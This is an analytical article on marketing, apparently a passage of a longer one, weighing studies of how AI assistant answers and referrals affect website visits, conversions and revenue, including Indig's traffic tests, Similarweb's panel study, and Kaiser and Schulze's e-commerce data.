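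Other broad samples gave results closer to Siege Media's. Stacker's *Inside AI traffic’s 796% growth, and why it converts more ready-to-buy visitors* (2026) reports that the marketing agency WebFX found a conversion advantage of about 1.2 times in 2.3 billion sessions from 2024 and 2025. EMARKETER's *AI search referrals deliver higher-value visits. But at what cost?* reports that among clients of another agency, Brainlabs, AI visitors were 1.5 times as likely as organic search visitors to complete a key event. SEO Works found 1.25 and Amsive found 1.06, so a modest advantage looks like the better starting assumption for a company without its own data. A B2B company that counts only serious enquiries has some reason to expect a larger one.

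A higher conversion rate also doesn't guarantee more revenue. AI visits earned more per session than organic search visits on fewer than half of Siege Media's websites with reliable revenue figures. Revenue per session is a better guide to a budget than the conversion rate, which counts a $20 order the same as a $2,000 order. Siege Media, however, calls revenue per session "the wrong lens" for a channel that is still growing.

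For B2B companies, the value of each lead can matter more than any of these ratios. The average website in Orbit Media's study got about 1,440 AI visits in a year and 28 leads from them, or just over two a month. If a $10,000 monthly retainer doubled the number of leads, each extra one would have to bring in about $4,300 in profit to cover the cost, counting only the leads that GA4 can trace to an assistant. A factory equipment manufacturer might easily earn that much per lead, but a company selling software for $50 a month almost certainly wouldn't.

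## Kevin Indig: does AI send visitors that analytics cannot trace?

Haynes and SEO Works counted only the AI visitors that analytics software could trace. Taylor argued against Haynes that such counts miss much of the value of AI answers. Kevin Indig tested this objection in *Does AI drive more direct traffic?*, the third study in Schwartz's article. Indig advises start-ups on growth and used to direct SEO at Shopify, according to the CHURN FM podcast episode *The Future of SEO in an AI-First world with Kevin Indig*.

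Indig looked for AI visitors that analytics can't trace on 12 websites and couldn't find them. But on many websites they would be too few to notice even if they outnumbered the AI visitors that GA4 traces.

### Lost sources and delayed visits

The source of an AI visit can get lost on the way to the website, in which case GA4 records the visit as Direct. Other people read a brand's name, close the assistant and visit the website days later. Hartzer writes of such visits, "There is no referral event to lose, because none was created." Better software might recover some lost sources, but it can't trace these delayed visits to the assistant because nobody clicked a link there.

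Wrenda's *70.6% of AI-Referred Clicks Land as "Direct" in GA4* (2026) reports that at least one major assistant removes the referrer from links in its answers for free users but keeps it for paying ones. A company that sells to businesses may therefore be able to trace more of its AI visitors than one that sells to consumers. Seer Interactive's *Your AI Traffic Is Hiding* is more optimistic, noting that ChatGPT and Perplexity include referrer information by default. It suggests that AI visits may be easier to trace than visits from older untraced sources, such as links in installed software.

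Lost sources and delayed visits should look different in analytics. When the source of a click is lost, the visitor still lands on the page the assistant linked to, which may be an article deep inside the website. Someone who remembers the company's name and visits later will more likely search for it on Google or type its main address, and so arrive at the homepage. MarTech's *Why AI visibility can increase direct traffic even when nobody clicks* calls this second pattern "read, remember, return" and says direct traffic and branded searches should rise together. If only direct traffic rises, MarTech suggests looking for another cause, such as email campaigns with faulty tracking.

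ChatGPT could lead to many delayed visits, because few of its sessions produce an immediate click. Forrester cites a study of desktop browsing in more than 45,000 US households by Shi, Zhu and Gu of Bocconi University, in which 5.2% of ChatGPT sessions led to a click on an outside link, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. At that rate, 52 of every 1,000 ChatGPT sessions would produce a click. If 5.5% of the other 948 led to a later visit, ChatGPT would produce roughly twice as many visits as clicks. However, many of those sessions are about homework or emails and mention no company, so the share that leads to a later visit could be much lower.

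### What Indig tested

Indig looked for visits whose source was lost by examining direct traffic to longtail pages, which each attract few visitors, typically because they answer one narrow question. He found that the amount of this traffic driven by AI was "not detectable yet".

Longtail pages make a good test because hardly anyone types an address like example.com/guides/depreciating-a-used-van from memory. They get little ordinary direct traffic, so extra visitors from AI should stand out. But a rise in direct traffic to an article could also come from people sharing it in a Slack group. Averi's *57% of Our Traffic Is "Direct/Unknown"* describes direct visits to a single article jumping within hours after somebody shares it in a Slack group for founders.

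The test of longtail pages also depends on which pages assistants send people to. On the B2B websites that Orbit Media examined, blog articles received the most AI visits, which suits the test. Ahrefs' *80% of Our AI Search Traffic Goes to Our Homepage, Product Pages, and Free Tools* describes nearly the opposite pattern. On such a website, most untraced AI visitors would land on pages that already get a lot of direct traffic, and the test would miss them. This pattern may have become more common since 7 May 2026, when ChatGPT made brand names more prominent and clickable. Growth-onomics reports that the change sent more people to homepages.

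Indig also compared AI search visibility with branded searches and total direct traffic, where delayed visits should appear, and found no reliable relationship. Forrester reports that he ran 632 tests across the 12 websites, and Schwartz quotes him describing the sites as "of different sectors and sizes". Some marketers say the connection is easy to see, including Tepper, who writes that direct traffic typically rises in weeks when AI answers name or cite a company more often. Similarweb's *Being Recommended in AI Makes Users 2.5x More Likely to Visit Your Site* also reaches the opposite conclusion to Indig's, from a different kind of data.

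### How many visitors could go unnoticed

As an invented example, take the website with 100,000 visits a month from Google and 730 from AI assistants. Suppose that GA4 misses as many AI visits as it traces, so another 730 arrive with no source and are counted as direct. The website also gets 40,000 direct visits a month from other people, and this number normally varies by about 5%, or 2,000. The untraced AI visits raise it by 1.8% to 40,730, which is within the normal range of 38,000 to 42,000, so the owner would see nothing unusual.

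More months of data would help, but only slowly. Suppose monthly visits have a standard deviation of 2,000, and the owner compares the 12 months before the AI visits began with the 12 months after. She would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of about 2,300 visits a month, which is three times the real increase of 730. To have the same chance of detecting 730, she would need almost ten years of data both before and after.

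A study of 12 such invented websites over the same two years could just about detect the effect, because their random ups and downs would partly cancel out. Indig's study of 12 real websites was probably less sensitive, because real traffic also varies with seasons, long-term trends and advertising campaigns, and visits from AI grew gradually instead of starting on a particular date. Neither Schwartz nor Forrester reports the length of the study period or the method of measuring visibility, and both would affect how small an effect the study could find.

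The longtail test is more sensitive. Suppose 240 of the 730 untraced visitors land on articles that otherwise get 1,000 direct visits a month, give or take 100. Direct traffic to those articles would rise by 24%, more than twice its normal variation, and the owner would probably notice within a few months. Indig's longtail result is therefore better evidence than his result for total direct traffic. It suggests that on his websites, either few AI visitors went untraced in GA4 or most of those who did landed on other pages.

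Indig ran 632 tests. If he used the customary 5% threshold for statistical significance, about 32 of them would have come out positive even if AI had no effect, so he was right to look for a consistent pattern rather than a few striking results. If AI did have an effect and each test had a 20% chance of detecting it, about 126 would have come out positive, which he could hardly have missed. With a 7% chance per test, the number would have been about 44, which he might well have taken for noise.

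Visibility is also hard to measure. Seer Interactive's *Can a prompt undo years brand building?* mentions Indig's earlier finding that only 2.3% of citations stayed the same over three runs of the same prompts. A weekly visibility score can therefore change while the brand's actual prominence stays the same. If half the variation in the score is such noise, and the true correlation between prominence and branded searches is 0.4, the measured correlation would be about 0.28. With 26 weeks of data, a correlation has to be about 0.39 to be statistically significant, so a researcher would usually miss this fairly strong relationship.

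Even a positive correlation would be hard to interpret, because a television campaign could raise both branded searches and mentions in AI answers. Controlled experiments avoid this problem. Southern (2026), in *Google AI Impressions Moved With No Clear Traffic Change In 10 Tests*, reports on one company's page tests, in which most of the changes that affected how often pages appeared in Google's AI results had no clear effect on organic traffic. The tests covered Google, not AI assistants, and could have missed a small effect.

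### Which claims the result contradicts

Indig's study is good evidence against the largest claims about untraced visitors. CodeDesign, a marketing agency, attributes 15–35% of a website's direct traffic to AI, citing research it doesn't name. On the invented website, which has 40,000 direct visits a month, that would be 6,000 to 14,000 visits, or three to seven times the normal variation. It's hard to see how Indig could have missed visits building up to that level on 12 websites.

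Indig could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 5% of direct traffic. That figure is rough because it comes from the invented example, and his longtail test could have detected a smaller effect if enough of the visitors sent by AI landed on longtail pages.

Indig acknowledges that "Some companies with outstanding AI growth might be able to detect this". If the 730 untraced visits grew to 7,300, they would add 18% to the website's direct traffic, and its owner would notice. The owner would still have to work out the cause, because a company that suddenly becomes popular in AI answers is often becoming popular elsewhere too.

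Wrenda describes a technology brand whose traced AI visits rose by 3,100 sessions (about 163%) in a year, while its direct traffic rose by 64,000 sessions (42%). Wrenda argues that the mismatch makes sense only if most AI visitors arrived without a referrer. But even if GA4 missed 70.6% of AI visitors, 3,100 extra traced visits would correspond to only about 7,400 extra untraced ones. That is 12% of the increase in direct traffic, so something else must have brought the other 88%.

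### Where the 70% figure comes from

The claim that GA4 files 70.6% of AI visits under Direct appears in several articles, including ones by Wrenda, Growth-onomics and Search Atlas, but it seems to come from a single dataset. Loamly, which sells software for detecting untraced AI visits, examined 446,405 visits and identified 20,428 as coming from AI. eCommerce Fastlane's *70% Of Your AI Traffic Is Filed As Direct* (2026) reports that 14,413 of those (70.6%) had no referrer.

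It's difficult to know whether a visit with no recorded source came from AI. In *How I Built Loamly* (Di Cesare), the company's founder explains some of its methods. The software uses the timing of a page load to estimate whether the visitor clicked a link or pasted an address, which he says is 65–78% accurate. It also analyzes mouse movements and scrolling, which he says is 75–90% accurate. Someone who pastes an address may have copied it from ChatGPT, but a colleague could also have sent it in a message.

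Errors of this size matter a lot when most visitors don't come from AI. Orbit Media's *Direct Traffic in GA4* found that direct traffic made up 36% of 56 million sessions across 145 GA4 accounts. If Loamly's dataset had the same share, about 161,000 of its visits would have had no known source, and the 14,413 flagged visits would be 9% of them. A detector that wrongly flagged one in ten ordinary visitors could produce that many even if there were no hidden AI visits.

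Loamly may make fewer mistakes by combining its methods, but it must also miss some real AI visitors, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 70.6%. If half of the 14,413 were mistakes, the figure would be 55%. Mistakes would also affect Loamly's finding, reported by eCommerce Fastlane, that hidden AI visitors converted at 10.21% and non-AI visitors at 2.46%, because somebody who pastes in a link from a friend may be just as ready to buy as a visitor from AI.

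Even if GA4 failed to trace 70.6% of AI visits, that would be consistent with Indig's result for total direct traffic. On the invented website, 730 traced visits would imply about 1,750 untraced ones, which is less than the normal variation of 2,000. Larger datasets suggest an even smaller effect. *Explaining AI referral traffic* (Rijo, 2026) cites an Ahrefs finding that ChatGPT sends 0.21% of website visits. If GA4 failed to trace 70.6% of ChatGPT's visits, the untraced ones would add another 0.5% of all visits, or about 1.4% of direct traffic, using Orbit Media's figure for direct traffic's share of visits.

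Untraced visitors could still matter to a company deciding whether to pay for GEO. If GA4 failed to trace 70.6% of the visitors from AI assistants, the true number would be 3.4 times what GA4 shows. If the untraced visitors also converted at the same rate as the traced ones, the 27-fold gap in conversions that Haynes found between Google and AI assistants would shrink to about eightfold.

### Asking customers and checking server logs

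Khim (2026), in *AI Visibility Measurement*, claims that 80–90% of leads from AI are mislabeled as organic. This figure can't describe the same visits as Loamly's 70.6%, because a visit can't count as both organic and direct. Khim recommends asking customers how they found the company, so the figure probably includes people who read about the company in an AI answer and then looked it up on Google. Those are delayed visits, while Loamly was looking for visits whose source was lost.

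The answers depend on who the customers are. In *Google Analytics 4 Is Lying To You About AI Traffic*, Dill (2026) writes about the direct traffic to his own product, PressMeGPT. People who sign up for a product with that name probably use AI more than most, so even if half of them said AI had sent them, other companies shouldn't expect the same share. Knotch's *The Hidden Influence of AI* proposes a looser measure, the share of visitors who say they used AI before arriving. That share could include people who had already chosen the company and asked an assistant only for its opening hours.

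Jiménez, who writes for the analytics company Sealmetrics, says in *AI Agent Traffic* that nobody has a reliable benchmark across websites for the amount of untraced AI traffic, and advises companies to measure their own. Wrenda suggests doing this with server logs, which record every request for a page, including requests by software. ChatGPT may fetch a page to answer a user's question, and the log records that request under the name ChatGPT-User. The company can then look for direct visits to the same page within five minutes before or after that request.

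This works much better on longtail pages than on a homepage. If a homepage gets 1,000 direct visits a day, about seven will fall within any ten-minute window by chance. For an article with two direct visits a day, the chance of even one is only about 1.4%, so repeated matches would be good evidence that GA4 is losing the source. Wrenda mentions an agency that made a simpler comparison of AI systems' requests and direct traffic, and found that they rose together, most clearly on longtail pages. That contradicts Indig, but Wrenda gives neither the agency's name nor its numbers, and a popular new article could attract more AI requests and more visits from shared links at the same time. Matching individual visits by the minute would help distinguish these explanations, though it would still miss people who read a name in an AI answer and visit the site a week later.

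## Similarweb: do people visit brands that an AI recommended?

*The Downstream Impact of AI Visibility*, which Similarweb published on 21 June 2026, is the main evidence for Taylor's argument that AI answers influence people who never click. Similarweb tracked what individual people asked ChatGPT and which websites they visited afterwards, so it could connect an answer to a later visit even if the person didn't click a link. Indig looked for the influence of AI answers in the traffic totals of 12 websites, which don't distinguish people who had read a recommendation from other visitors.

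### Following people for a week

Similarweb used data from a panel of people in the United States who agreed to let it record their desktop browsing. According to PPC Land, the study ran from July to December 2025 and covered two competing brands in each of the finance, travel and beauty industries. Similarweb selected people who asked ChatGPT about one of these industries and got an answer that recommended one of the brands. It then counted how many visited that brand's website, and how many visited its competitor's, over the next seven days. It left out anyone who had named the brand in the prompt or visited its website in the previous four weeks.

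| ChatGPT recommended | Visited that brand | Visited the competitor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Express | 7.2% | 3.1% (Capital One) | 2.3 |
| Capital One | 14.2% | 3.8% (American Express) | 3.7 |
| Skyscanner | 9.5% | 7.6% (Kayak) | 1.3 |
| Kayak | 12.0% | 3.4% (Skyscanner) | 3.5 |
| Sephora | 7.9% | 3.3% (Ulta) | 2.4 |
| Ulta | 7.6% | 4.6% (Sephora) | 1.7 |

Similarweb's headline finding is that a recommendation makes people 2.5 times more likely to visit a brand's site. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT recommendations drive more brand website visits* explains that the comparison is with the direct competitor. The six ratios do average 2.5. Similarweb says it tracked "thousands" of journeys but doesn't say how many belong to each brand. If each row of the table represents about 1,000 people, chance could explain Skyscanner's small lead over Kayak, but not the other gaps.

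In every row, at least 82% of people visited neither website, but Similarweb's *AI Search Trends*, a marketing post about the same study, claims that "Most of them visited the brand's website". The post ends by offering a free trial of the company's AI search product. Similarweb sells data on AI search visibility, and its *AI Discovery Surges* advertises the company's ability to connect that visibility to traffic and conversions. Similarweb gains if marketers believe the connection is strong, so its figures deserve more trust than its summaries of them.

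### How the visitors arrived

Only 8.8% of the visits that followed a recommendation came through a link in an AI assistant. Search brought 55.9% and direct traffic 19.9%. Similarweb describes the search visits as branded searches, which would mean most people remembered the name and looked it up. But its chart has a single category for search, which presumably also includes people who typed "best travel credit card" and clicked on American Express, so the share from branded searches may be lower than 55.9%.

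Among visits with no AI recommendation beforehand, 40.4% came from search and 38.8% were direct. These visitors spent about half as long on the website as those who had received a recommendation (5.6 minutes against 11.8). Similarweb takes the longer visits as a sign that people arrive from AI ready to engage. A simpler explanation is that Similarweb limited the recommendation group to people who hadn't visited for four weeks, while the other group seems to include regular customers. A regular customer might make a short, direct visit to a bank's website to check a balance.

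Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *Straight to the Product*, avoided this problem by comparing what people did after a recommendation with what the same people usually did. Both work for Scrunch AI, which also sells analyses of how brands appear in AI answers. They linked people's conversations with five assistants to their later visits to 20 large online retailers. A web search came before 54% of visits that followed a recommendation and 55% of usual visits. So a recommendation may not make people more likely to arrive through search, though it seems to change what they search for. When people searched in the half hour before their first visit, 28% of the searches named the product in the answer, compared with 1% in earlier weeks.

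In both studies, few people used the assistant's link. Iannelli and Ai found no sign that the link was used in 89% of visits after a recommendation, and Similarweb's figures imply 91%. A retailer that counts only AI referrals would miss about nine in ten of these visits, although many of them would have happened without the recommendation.

### Fame, prior interest and the wording of the question

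People who ask about a product are already more likely than average to buy one, but Similarweb's comparison largely controls for this because everyone in the table had asked about the industry. If ChatGPT had no influence, we would expect people who generally wanted a new card to visit either company.

Famous brands are a harder problem because they get both more recommendations and more visits. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), language models chose among ten skincare products that differed only in brand name, and they picked the one real brand over nine invented ones in all 670 trials. A study that compared recommended brands with other brands without adjusting for fame would therefore count some of the effect of fame as an effect of AI.

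Similarweb's data allow a better comparison, between visits to a brand after ChatGPT recommended it and visits to the same brand after ChatGPT recommended its competitor. Kayak seems to be the more popular travel site with this panel, since 7.6% visited it after ChatGPT recommended Skyscanner. But 12.0% visited it after ChatGPT recommended Kayak, which is 1.6 times as many. For Capital One the ratio is 4.6 (14.2% against 3.1%). People were more likely to visit each of the six brands when ChatGPT recommended it, and the average ratio is again about 2.5. Fame alone can't explain this difference, because a brand is equally famous in both cases.

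Prior interest in a brand could explain why people visit its website after ChatGPT recommends it. Suppose a man is thinking of applying for an American Express card because he saw an ad for its airport lounges. He asks ChatGPT which card gives the best lounge access, it recommends American Express, and he visits the website the next day. Another man wants a card with no annual fee and has Capital One in mind. ChatGPT recommends Capital One, and he visits its website. Both men would have made these visits without ChatGPT, but the visits would count as evidence of its influence. Leaving out prompts that name the brand doesn't remove these men from the data, because neither named one.

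The four-week rule removes most of the recent customers, but not all. The panel covers only desktop browsing, so a cardholder who manages his account in a phone app would count as new. Someone who orders from Sephora every two months would also count as new.

Iannelli and Ai (*From Prompt to Purchase*, 2026) show how much existing customers can distort such a study. When they included every mention of a brand, visits to its website rose by 2.37 percentage points in the following week. But visits were already 1.68 points above normal in the three days before the mention. Many of the mentions were incidental, such as a reference to "your Netflix download" in a conversation with a Netflix subscriber. After they subtracted the earlier rise and the change for similar brands, about 0.5 points remained. The early rise appeared even when the assistant was the first to name the brand, so excluding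 prompts that contain the name isn't enough to remove the distortion.

They then looked only at real recommendations to people who had shown no interest in the brand during the previous week. Of these people, 5.5% visited its website within seven days, compared with 3.1% in similar weeks before the conversation. This 1.8-fold increase is smaller than Similarweb's but still clear. The share who searched for the brand rose from 2.9% to 7.2%. Extending the one-week rule to four weeks, like Similarweb's, raised the gain in website visits from 2.4 points to 4.5. This isn't stronger evidence, because the comparison weeks fall within those four weeks, and the rule excludes anyone who visited the brand then.

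Iannelli and Ai also checked similar brands that the same answers left out. Visits to those brands rose by 0.3 points, against 2.7 for the recommended ones, so a general increase in shopping can't explain most of the effect. The rise also casts doubt on Similarweb's claim that AI search visibility is "zero-sum". If recommendations mainly took visitors away from competitors, visits to the brands left out should have fallen.

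The strongest evidence comes from their study of retailers, because it concerns particular products. On days when people opened a product page at the store the assistant had named, 44% viewed a product from their own answer. When Iannelli and Ai substituted an answer that someone else had received to a similar request about the same store, the share was 1.5%. Few of these people seem to have chosen the product beforehand, since shoppers had mentioned only 8% of the matching products earlier in the conversation. However, only about two in every 100 answers that named a specific product led to a visit to its page within a day.

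### What a randomized comparison would look like

The man who wants lounge access is a problem for Similarweb's comparison because his interests determine which brand he sees. Iannelli and Ai propose removing that link by having an assistant choose at random among several suitable products. For example, when a question has two equally good answers, the assistant could name American Express to a random half of the people who ask and Capital One to the other half. The two groups would then be alike on average in what they wanted and which brands they already knew, so any later difference in visits would come from the recommendation. With a third group whose answers named neither brand, researchers could also measure how many people visit without a recommendation, which they can't do with Similarweb's comparison.

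Such a test would need nearly 7,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in visits from 4% to 5%. That is easy for the maker of a popular assistant but difficult for anyone else. If the test also tracked both groups' purchases, the result would be much closer to what a company needs to know.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a smaller experiment of this kind, in which 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to promote, so about 20% of people would choose a promoted book if promotion had no effect. When the chatbot showed these books first without arguing for them, 26.8% of people chose one. When it argued for them, 61.2% did.

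The experiment leaves little doubt that a chatbot can change what people choose. It also suggests that the strength of the recommendation matters a lot, but a company that pays for GEO can't instruct ChatGPT to argue for its product. The participants were choosing a free book during the experiment, which takes much less commitment than opening a bank account a week later.

### Rand Fishkin's reading

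Fishkin, the marketer who sums up the October studies in the video in Schwartz's article, had discussed Similarweb's study four months earlier. He contributed to that study and founded SparkToro, which sells audience research. In SparkToro's *New Research from Similarweb* (2026), he calls the study "an excellent first look" and concludes that AI answers probably influence visits to almost every company. He says the influence is "small right now" but probably growing, and likely to be large in some industries and tiny in others.

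He also raises three questions that the study leaves open. The first is whether these people would have found the brands anyway because of prior interest. The second is whether the result holds for small, unknown brands. All six brands in the study are well known, and people may be more willing to look up a name they recognise. Iannelli and Ai found no reliable relationship between a brand's familiarity and the size of the effect, but they too studied mostly famous brands. Fishkin's third question is how AI answers compare with other kinds of exposure, such as the top position on Google or an Instagram video, which a company with a fixed marketing budget needs to know.

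In Similarweb's data, search is a far larger channel than direct traffic. Fishkin reverses the channel figures in the accompanying video, saying that people influenced by AI use search less and go directly to websites more. He suggests that companies check whether their direct traffic rises along with their AI search visibility, but branded searches are a better measure because search is the larger channel.

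### Why Indig could have found no effect

Indig (2026) found no reliable effect on direct traffic or branded searches, but both findings can be right. Similarweb counted only people who had received a recommendation, and they may be a small part of a website's audience.

In Similarweb's table, an average of 9.7% of people visited the recommended brand and 4.3% visited the competitor. If the whole difference is due to the recommendation, every 100 recommendations produce 5.4 extra visitors. About a fifth of them, or one person, would arrive as direct traffic. The invented website in the previous section gets 40,000 direct visits a month, and that number normally varies by 2,000. ChatGPT would have to recommend the site to roughly 186,000 people a month to add 2,000 direct visits.

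The website's 730 AI referrals suggest a much smaller audience. If 9.7% of people visit after a recommendation and 8.8% of those visitors use the link, 730 referrals correspond to about 85,000 recommendations. These would produce about 4,600 extra visits. About 920 of them would be direct, which is less than half the normal variation.

The effect on branded searches should be easier to see, but Indig compared changes in visibility with changes in searches. Up to 2,600 of the extra visits would come through search, so a 20% rise in the website's visibility would add about 500. On a website with 30,000 visits a month from branded searches, this is an increase of less than 2%, which a sale or a holiday could easily hide. Indig's summary of his article also mentions bots, which would add noise to the direct traffic.

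Indig's more sensitive test, of longtail pages, would have missed anyone who looked up a brand by name and landed on its homepage.

Even an effect this small could cover a $10,000 monthly retainer, which would take 40 extra conversions worth $250 each. If 3% of the extra visitors converted, as visitors from Google did in Haynes's data, a company would need about 1,300 extra visitors. To get them, the spending would have to produce about 24,000 additional recommendations a month on Similarweb's figures, or about 55,000 on the more cautious estimate of 2.4 extra visitors per 100 recommendations. A national credit card company might get that many, but a small maker of accounting software would need customers worth far more than $250.

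## Kaiser and Schulze: sales from ChatGPT visitors in 973 online shops

Similarweb followed people only as far as a brand's website, so its study can't show whether they bought anything. Maximilian Kaiser of the University of Hamburg and Christian Schulze of the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management used records of orders and their value from 973 online shops with about $20 billion in combined annual revenue. Their study, *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites*, was published in *Marketing Science* in April 2026. The data run from late July 2024 to early August 2025, when a visit from ChatGPT was worth less to a shop than a visit from almost any other source. Newer figures for US retailers show the opposite.

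The data came from the shops' own Google Analytics accounts, through the market research company Grips Intelligence, which employs Kaiser. They cover 10.5 billion visits and 165 million purchases. Only 50,251 of those purchases followed a click in ChatGPT, and at the end of the year ChatGPT still brought less than 0.2% of visits.

### How ChatGPT compared with other channels

The main analysis covers the last six months. Kaiser and Schulze counted visits and purchases for each combination of week, shop, device type and channel. The median ChatGPT entry contained no purchases, so most of the conversion rates in a plain average would be zero. The researchers used regression models that account for the number of visits behind each entry and control for shop, device and month. This largely avoids the pooling problem in Haynes's figures, because differences between shops are no longer mistaken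 for differences between channels.

The first three columns below give each channel's difference from ChatGPT after these adjustments. The last column is total revenue divided by total visits, without adjustments. An affiliate is a website, such as a voucher site, that earns a commission on the sales it sends.

| Channel | Conversion rate | Average order | Revenue per session | Unadjusted revenue per session |
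|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliate links | 86% higher | $24.70 higher | $3.57 higher | $3.59 |
| Email | 32% higher | $10.50 higher | $2.69 higher | $2.38 |
| Direct | 33% higher | $13.50 higher | $3.07 higher | $2.12 |
| Paid search | 45% higher | no clear difference | $1.95 higher | $2.09 |
| Organic search | 13% higher | no clear difference | $1.01 higher | $1.82 |
| ChatGPT | – | – | – | $1.47 |
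| Paid social | 53% lower | no clear difference | $0.72 lower | $0.43 |

ChatGPT outperformed only paid social (advertising on platforms such as Instagram). It is uncertain whether its conversion rate is lower than that of organic search, because the difference was not statistically significant in half of the 12 alternative versions of the analysis. The evidence that it brings in less revenue per session than organic search is clearer.

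That deficit is $1.01 after adjustment but only $0.35 in the raw totals. The raw totals understate it partly because ChatGPT sends more of its visitors to expensive shops. Orders from ChatGPT visitors averaged $137, compared with $124 for all orders, but within the same shop they were no larger than orders from other channels.

### Complex products

ChatGPT may help more with purchases that require comparing many conditions, such as business insurance, than with simpler ones, such as a football shirt. To test this, Kaiser and Schulze had three language models classify the websites' categories by complexity. The complex group included finance, vehicles, heavy industry and business services, and the simple group included sports, news and entertainment.

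Websites in the complex group got 4.6 times as large a share of their traffic from ChatGPT. On these websites, ChatGPT visitors also converted better than visitors from organic search, email and direct traffic, and their revenue per session was close to that of search visitors.

This fits the idea that ChatGPT is most useful when there is a lot to compare, but the test is indirect because it compares whole websites rather than products. Kaiser and Schulze also caution that a conversion can mean different things in different categories. Neither group includes either of the two largest categories in the data, general shopping and lifestyle (which covers fashion and beauty), so the comparison is of little use to a clothes shop.

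### The trend from August 2024 to July 2025

The published totals also allow a rough calculation of how ChatGPT visits changed during the year:

| | Aug 2024–Jan 2025 | Feb–Apr 2025 | May–Jul 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion rate | 0.76% | 0.89% | 1.14% |
| Average order | $152 | $138 | $136 |
| Revenue per session | $1.15 | $1.23 | $1.56 |
| Compared with an average visit | 57% | 65% | 81% |

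The conversion rate rose by half, but revenue per session rose by only about a third because orders got smaller. Kaiser and Schulze found the same pattern in their regressions. They think shoppers getting better at using ChatGPT may explain it, because websites with younger or more technically minded visitors also had higher conversion rates and smaller orders from ChatGPT.

Kaiser and Schulze then projected the trends a year ahead with four models. In three of them, a visit from ChatGPT would still earn less than a visit from organic search in the summer of 2026. It would catch up only in the most optimistic model.

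### Adobe's figures for 2026

Adobe, which sells marketing and analytics software, regularly publishes figures from more than a trillion visits to US retail sites. It compares visitors who clicked a link in an AI service with all other visitors. According to the trade magazine Chain Store Age, the AI visitors converted 38% worse in March 2025 and 42% better a year later.

Adobe's *AI Traffic Trends Report* (2026) describes a similar reversal in revenue. In July 2025, a non-AI visit was worth 128% more than an AI visit, so an AI visit earned 44 cents for every dollar from a non-AI visit. By July 2026, it earned $1.53. *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the advantage had grown again by September. The latest figures, for 30 November, are in Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026).

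| AI visits compared with all other visits | Conversion rate | Revenue per visit | Average order (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Monday 2025 | 17% higher | 35% higher | 15% higher |
| March 2026 | 42% higher | 37% higher | 4% lower |
| July 2026 | 60% higher | 53% higher | 4% lower |
| September 2026 | 90% higher | 83% higher | 4% lower |
| Cyber Monday 2026 | 72% higher | 103% higher | 18% higher |

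The direction of the change is more certain than its size. For roughly the same months of 2025, a ChatGPT visit comes to 81% of an average visit in Kaiser and Schulze's totals and 44% in Adobe's data, so the two sets of shops clearly differ. Adobe also publishes only relative figures and, according to Chief Marketer, would not reveal the underlying conversion rates.

Adobe's broad comparison group, which includes weak channels such as paid social, probably does little to favour AI. In Kaiser and Schulze's data, the average visit earned $1.91 and a visit from organic search earned $1.82, so a visitor worth 53% more than average would also be worth much more than a search visitor.

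A newer working paper by Kaiser and Schulze also supports the reversal. Von Hoffman (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's paid traffic is worth far less than Google's* that, in this paper, unpaid ChatGPT referrals converted at 2.21% before ChatGPT began showing advertisements, while Google search ads converted at 1.17%. In the earlier study, visitors from paid search converted 45% better than those from ChatGPT. The two papers cover different sets of shops but use the same data supplier, which is not the company behind the retail series. Retailers setting budgets now should therefore not rely on the 2025 ranking.

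### Why revenue per session matters more

Revenue per session combines the two things that determine what a visit brings in:

**Revenue per session = conversion rate × average order value**

Adobe's figures show how the conversion rate alone can mislead a retailer about the value of AI visitors. Their advantage in conversion rate was smaller on Cyber Monday 2026 than in September (72% against 90%), but their advantage in revenue per visit was larger (103% against 83%) because their orders were bigger. Perhaps people ask AI for help with expensive electronics when discounts are large, though Adobe doesn't break the figures down that way.

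Revenue per session also makes it easy to compare what a channel brings in with what it costs. The average shop in Kaiser and Schulze's data took about $21 million a year, and by mid-2025 ChatGPT brought it about $1,500 a month. Adobe found that AI's share of retail visits grew by 62% over the next year. If this shop's visits from ChatGPT grew as fast, and their value rose from 81% to 153% of an average visit, they would now bring in about $4,600 a month. At a 30% profit margin, that is less than $1,400 in profit. GEO work costing $10,000 a month would have to add more than seven times that profit to pay for itself through traceable purchases.

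### Optimising's Australian shops

James Richardson, founder of the Australian agency Optimising, writes in AdNews' *We ran the numbers on whether AI visibility makes you money* (2026) that ChatGPT referrals to the online brands the agency tracks among its clients grew by a median of 76.8% in three months. Revenue credited to AI was still only about 0.1% of the total.

The numbers are small in the agency's benchmark for 61 online shops. AI assistants brought them 41,335 visits, 332 purchases and $48,705, or about 680 visits, five purchases and $800 per shop. At $1.18 a visit, a shop that went from 100 visits to 177 would gain around $90. Some of the growth also starts from zero, as nearly one brand in ten had received its first visit from ChatGPT.

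Richardson reports conversion rates of 2.9% for AI and 6.0% for organic search, which contradicts Adobe's finding that AI visitors convert better. But 332 purchases from 41,335 visits is a rate of 0.8%. The 2.9% may be an average of the shops' separate rates, or may include actions other than purchases. Until Optimising explains the difference, its revenue figures are more useful than its conversion rates.

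### Visits that companies pay ChatGPT for

On 9 February 2026, ChatGPT began showing ads in the United States as labelled cards below its answers. *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Kaiser and Schulze studied these ads in their October 2026 working paper. In US traffic, a visit from a ChatGPT ad brought a shop $0.89, and a visit from a Google search ad brought $2.45. The conversion rates were 0.37% for ChatGPT ads and 1.17% for Google search ads.

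The price of ads makes the comparison worse for ChatGPT. The largest advertiser whose costs are public paid $1.72 per ChatGPT click. At that price, a dollar spent on ChatGPT ads brings in $0.52 of revenue, compared with $3.40 for Google search ads, according to Frankfurt School of Finance & Management's *ChatGPT advertising delivers more than six times less value for money* (2026). Other advertisers may pay less, but a ChatGPT click would have to cost about $0.26 to match Google's return.

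Among the 102 advertisers with complete revenue data, 82% made no sales from their ChatGPT ads. Some of them may have had too few clicks to expect a sale, since one sale takes about 270 clicks on average at a conversion rate of 0.37%.

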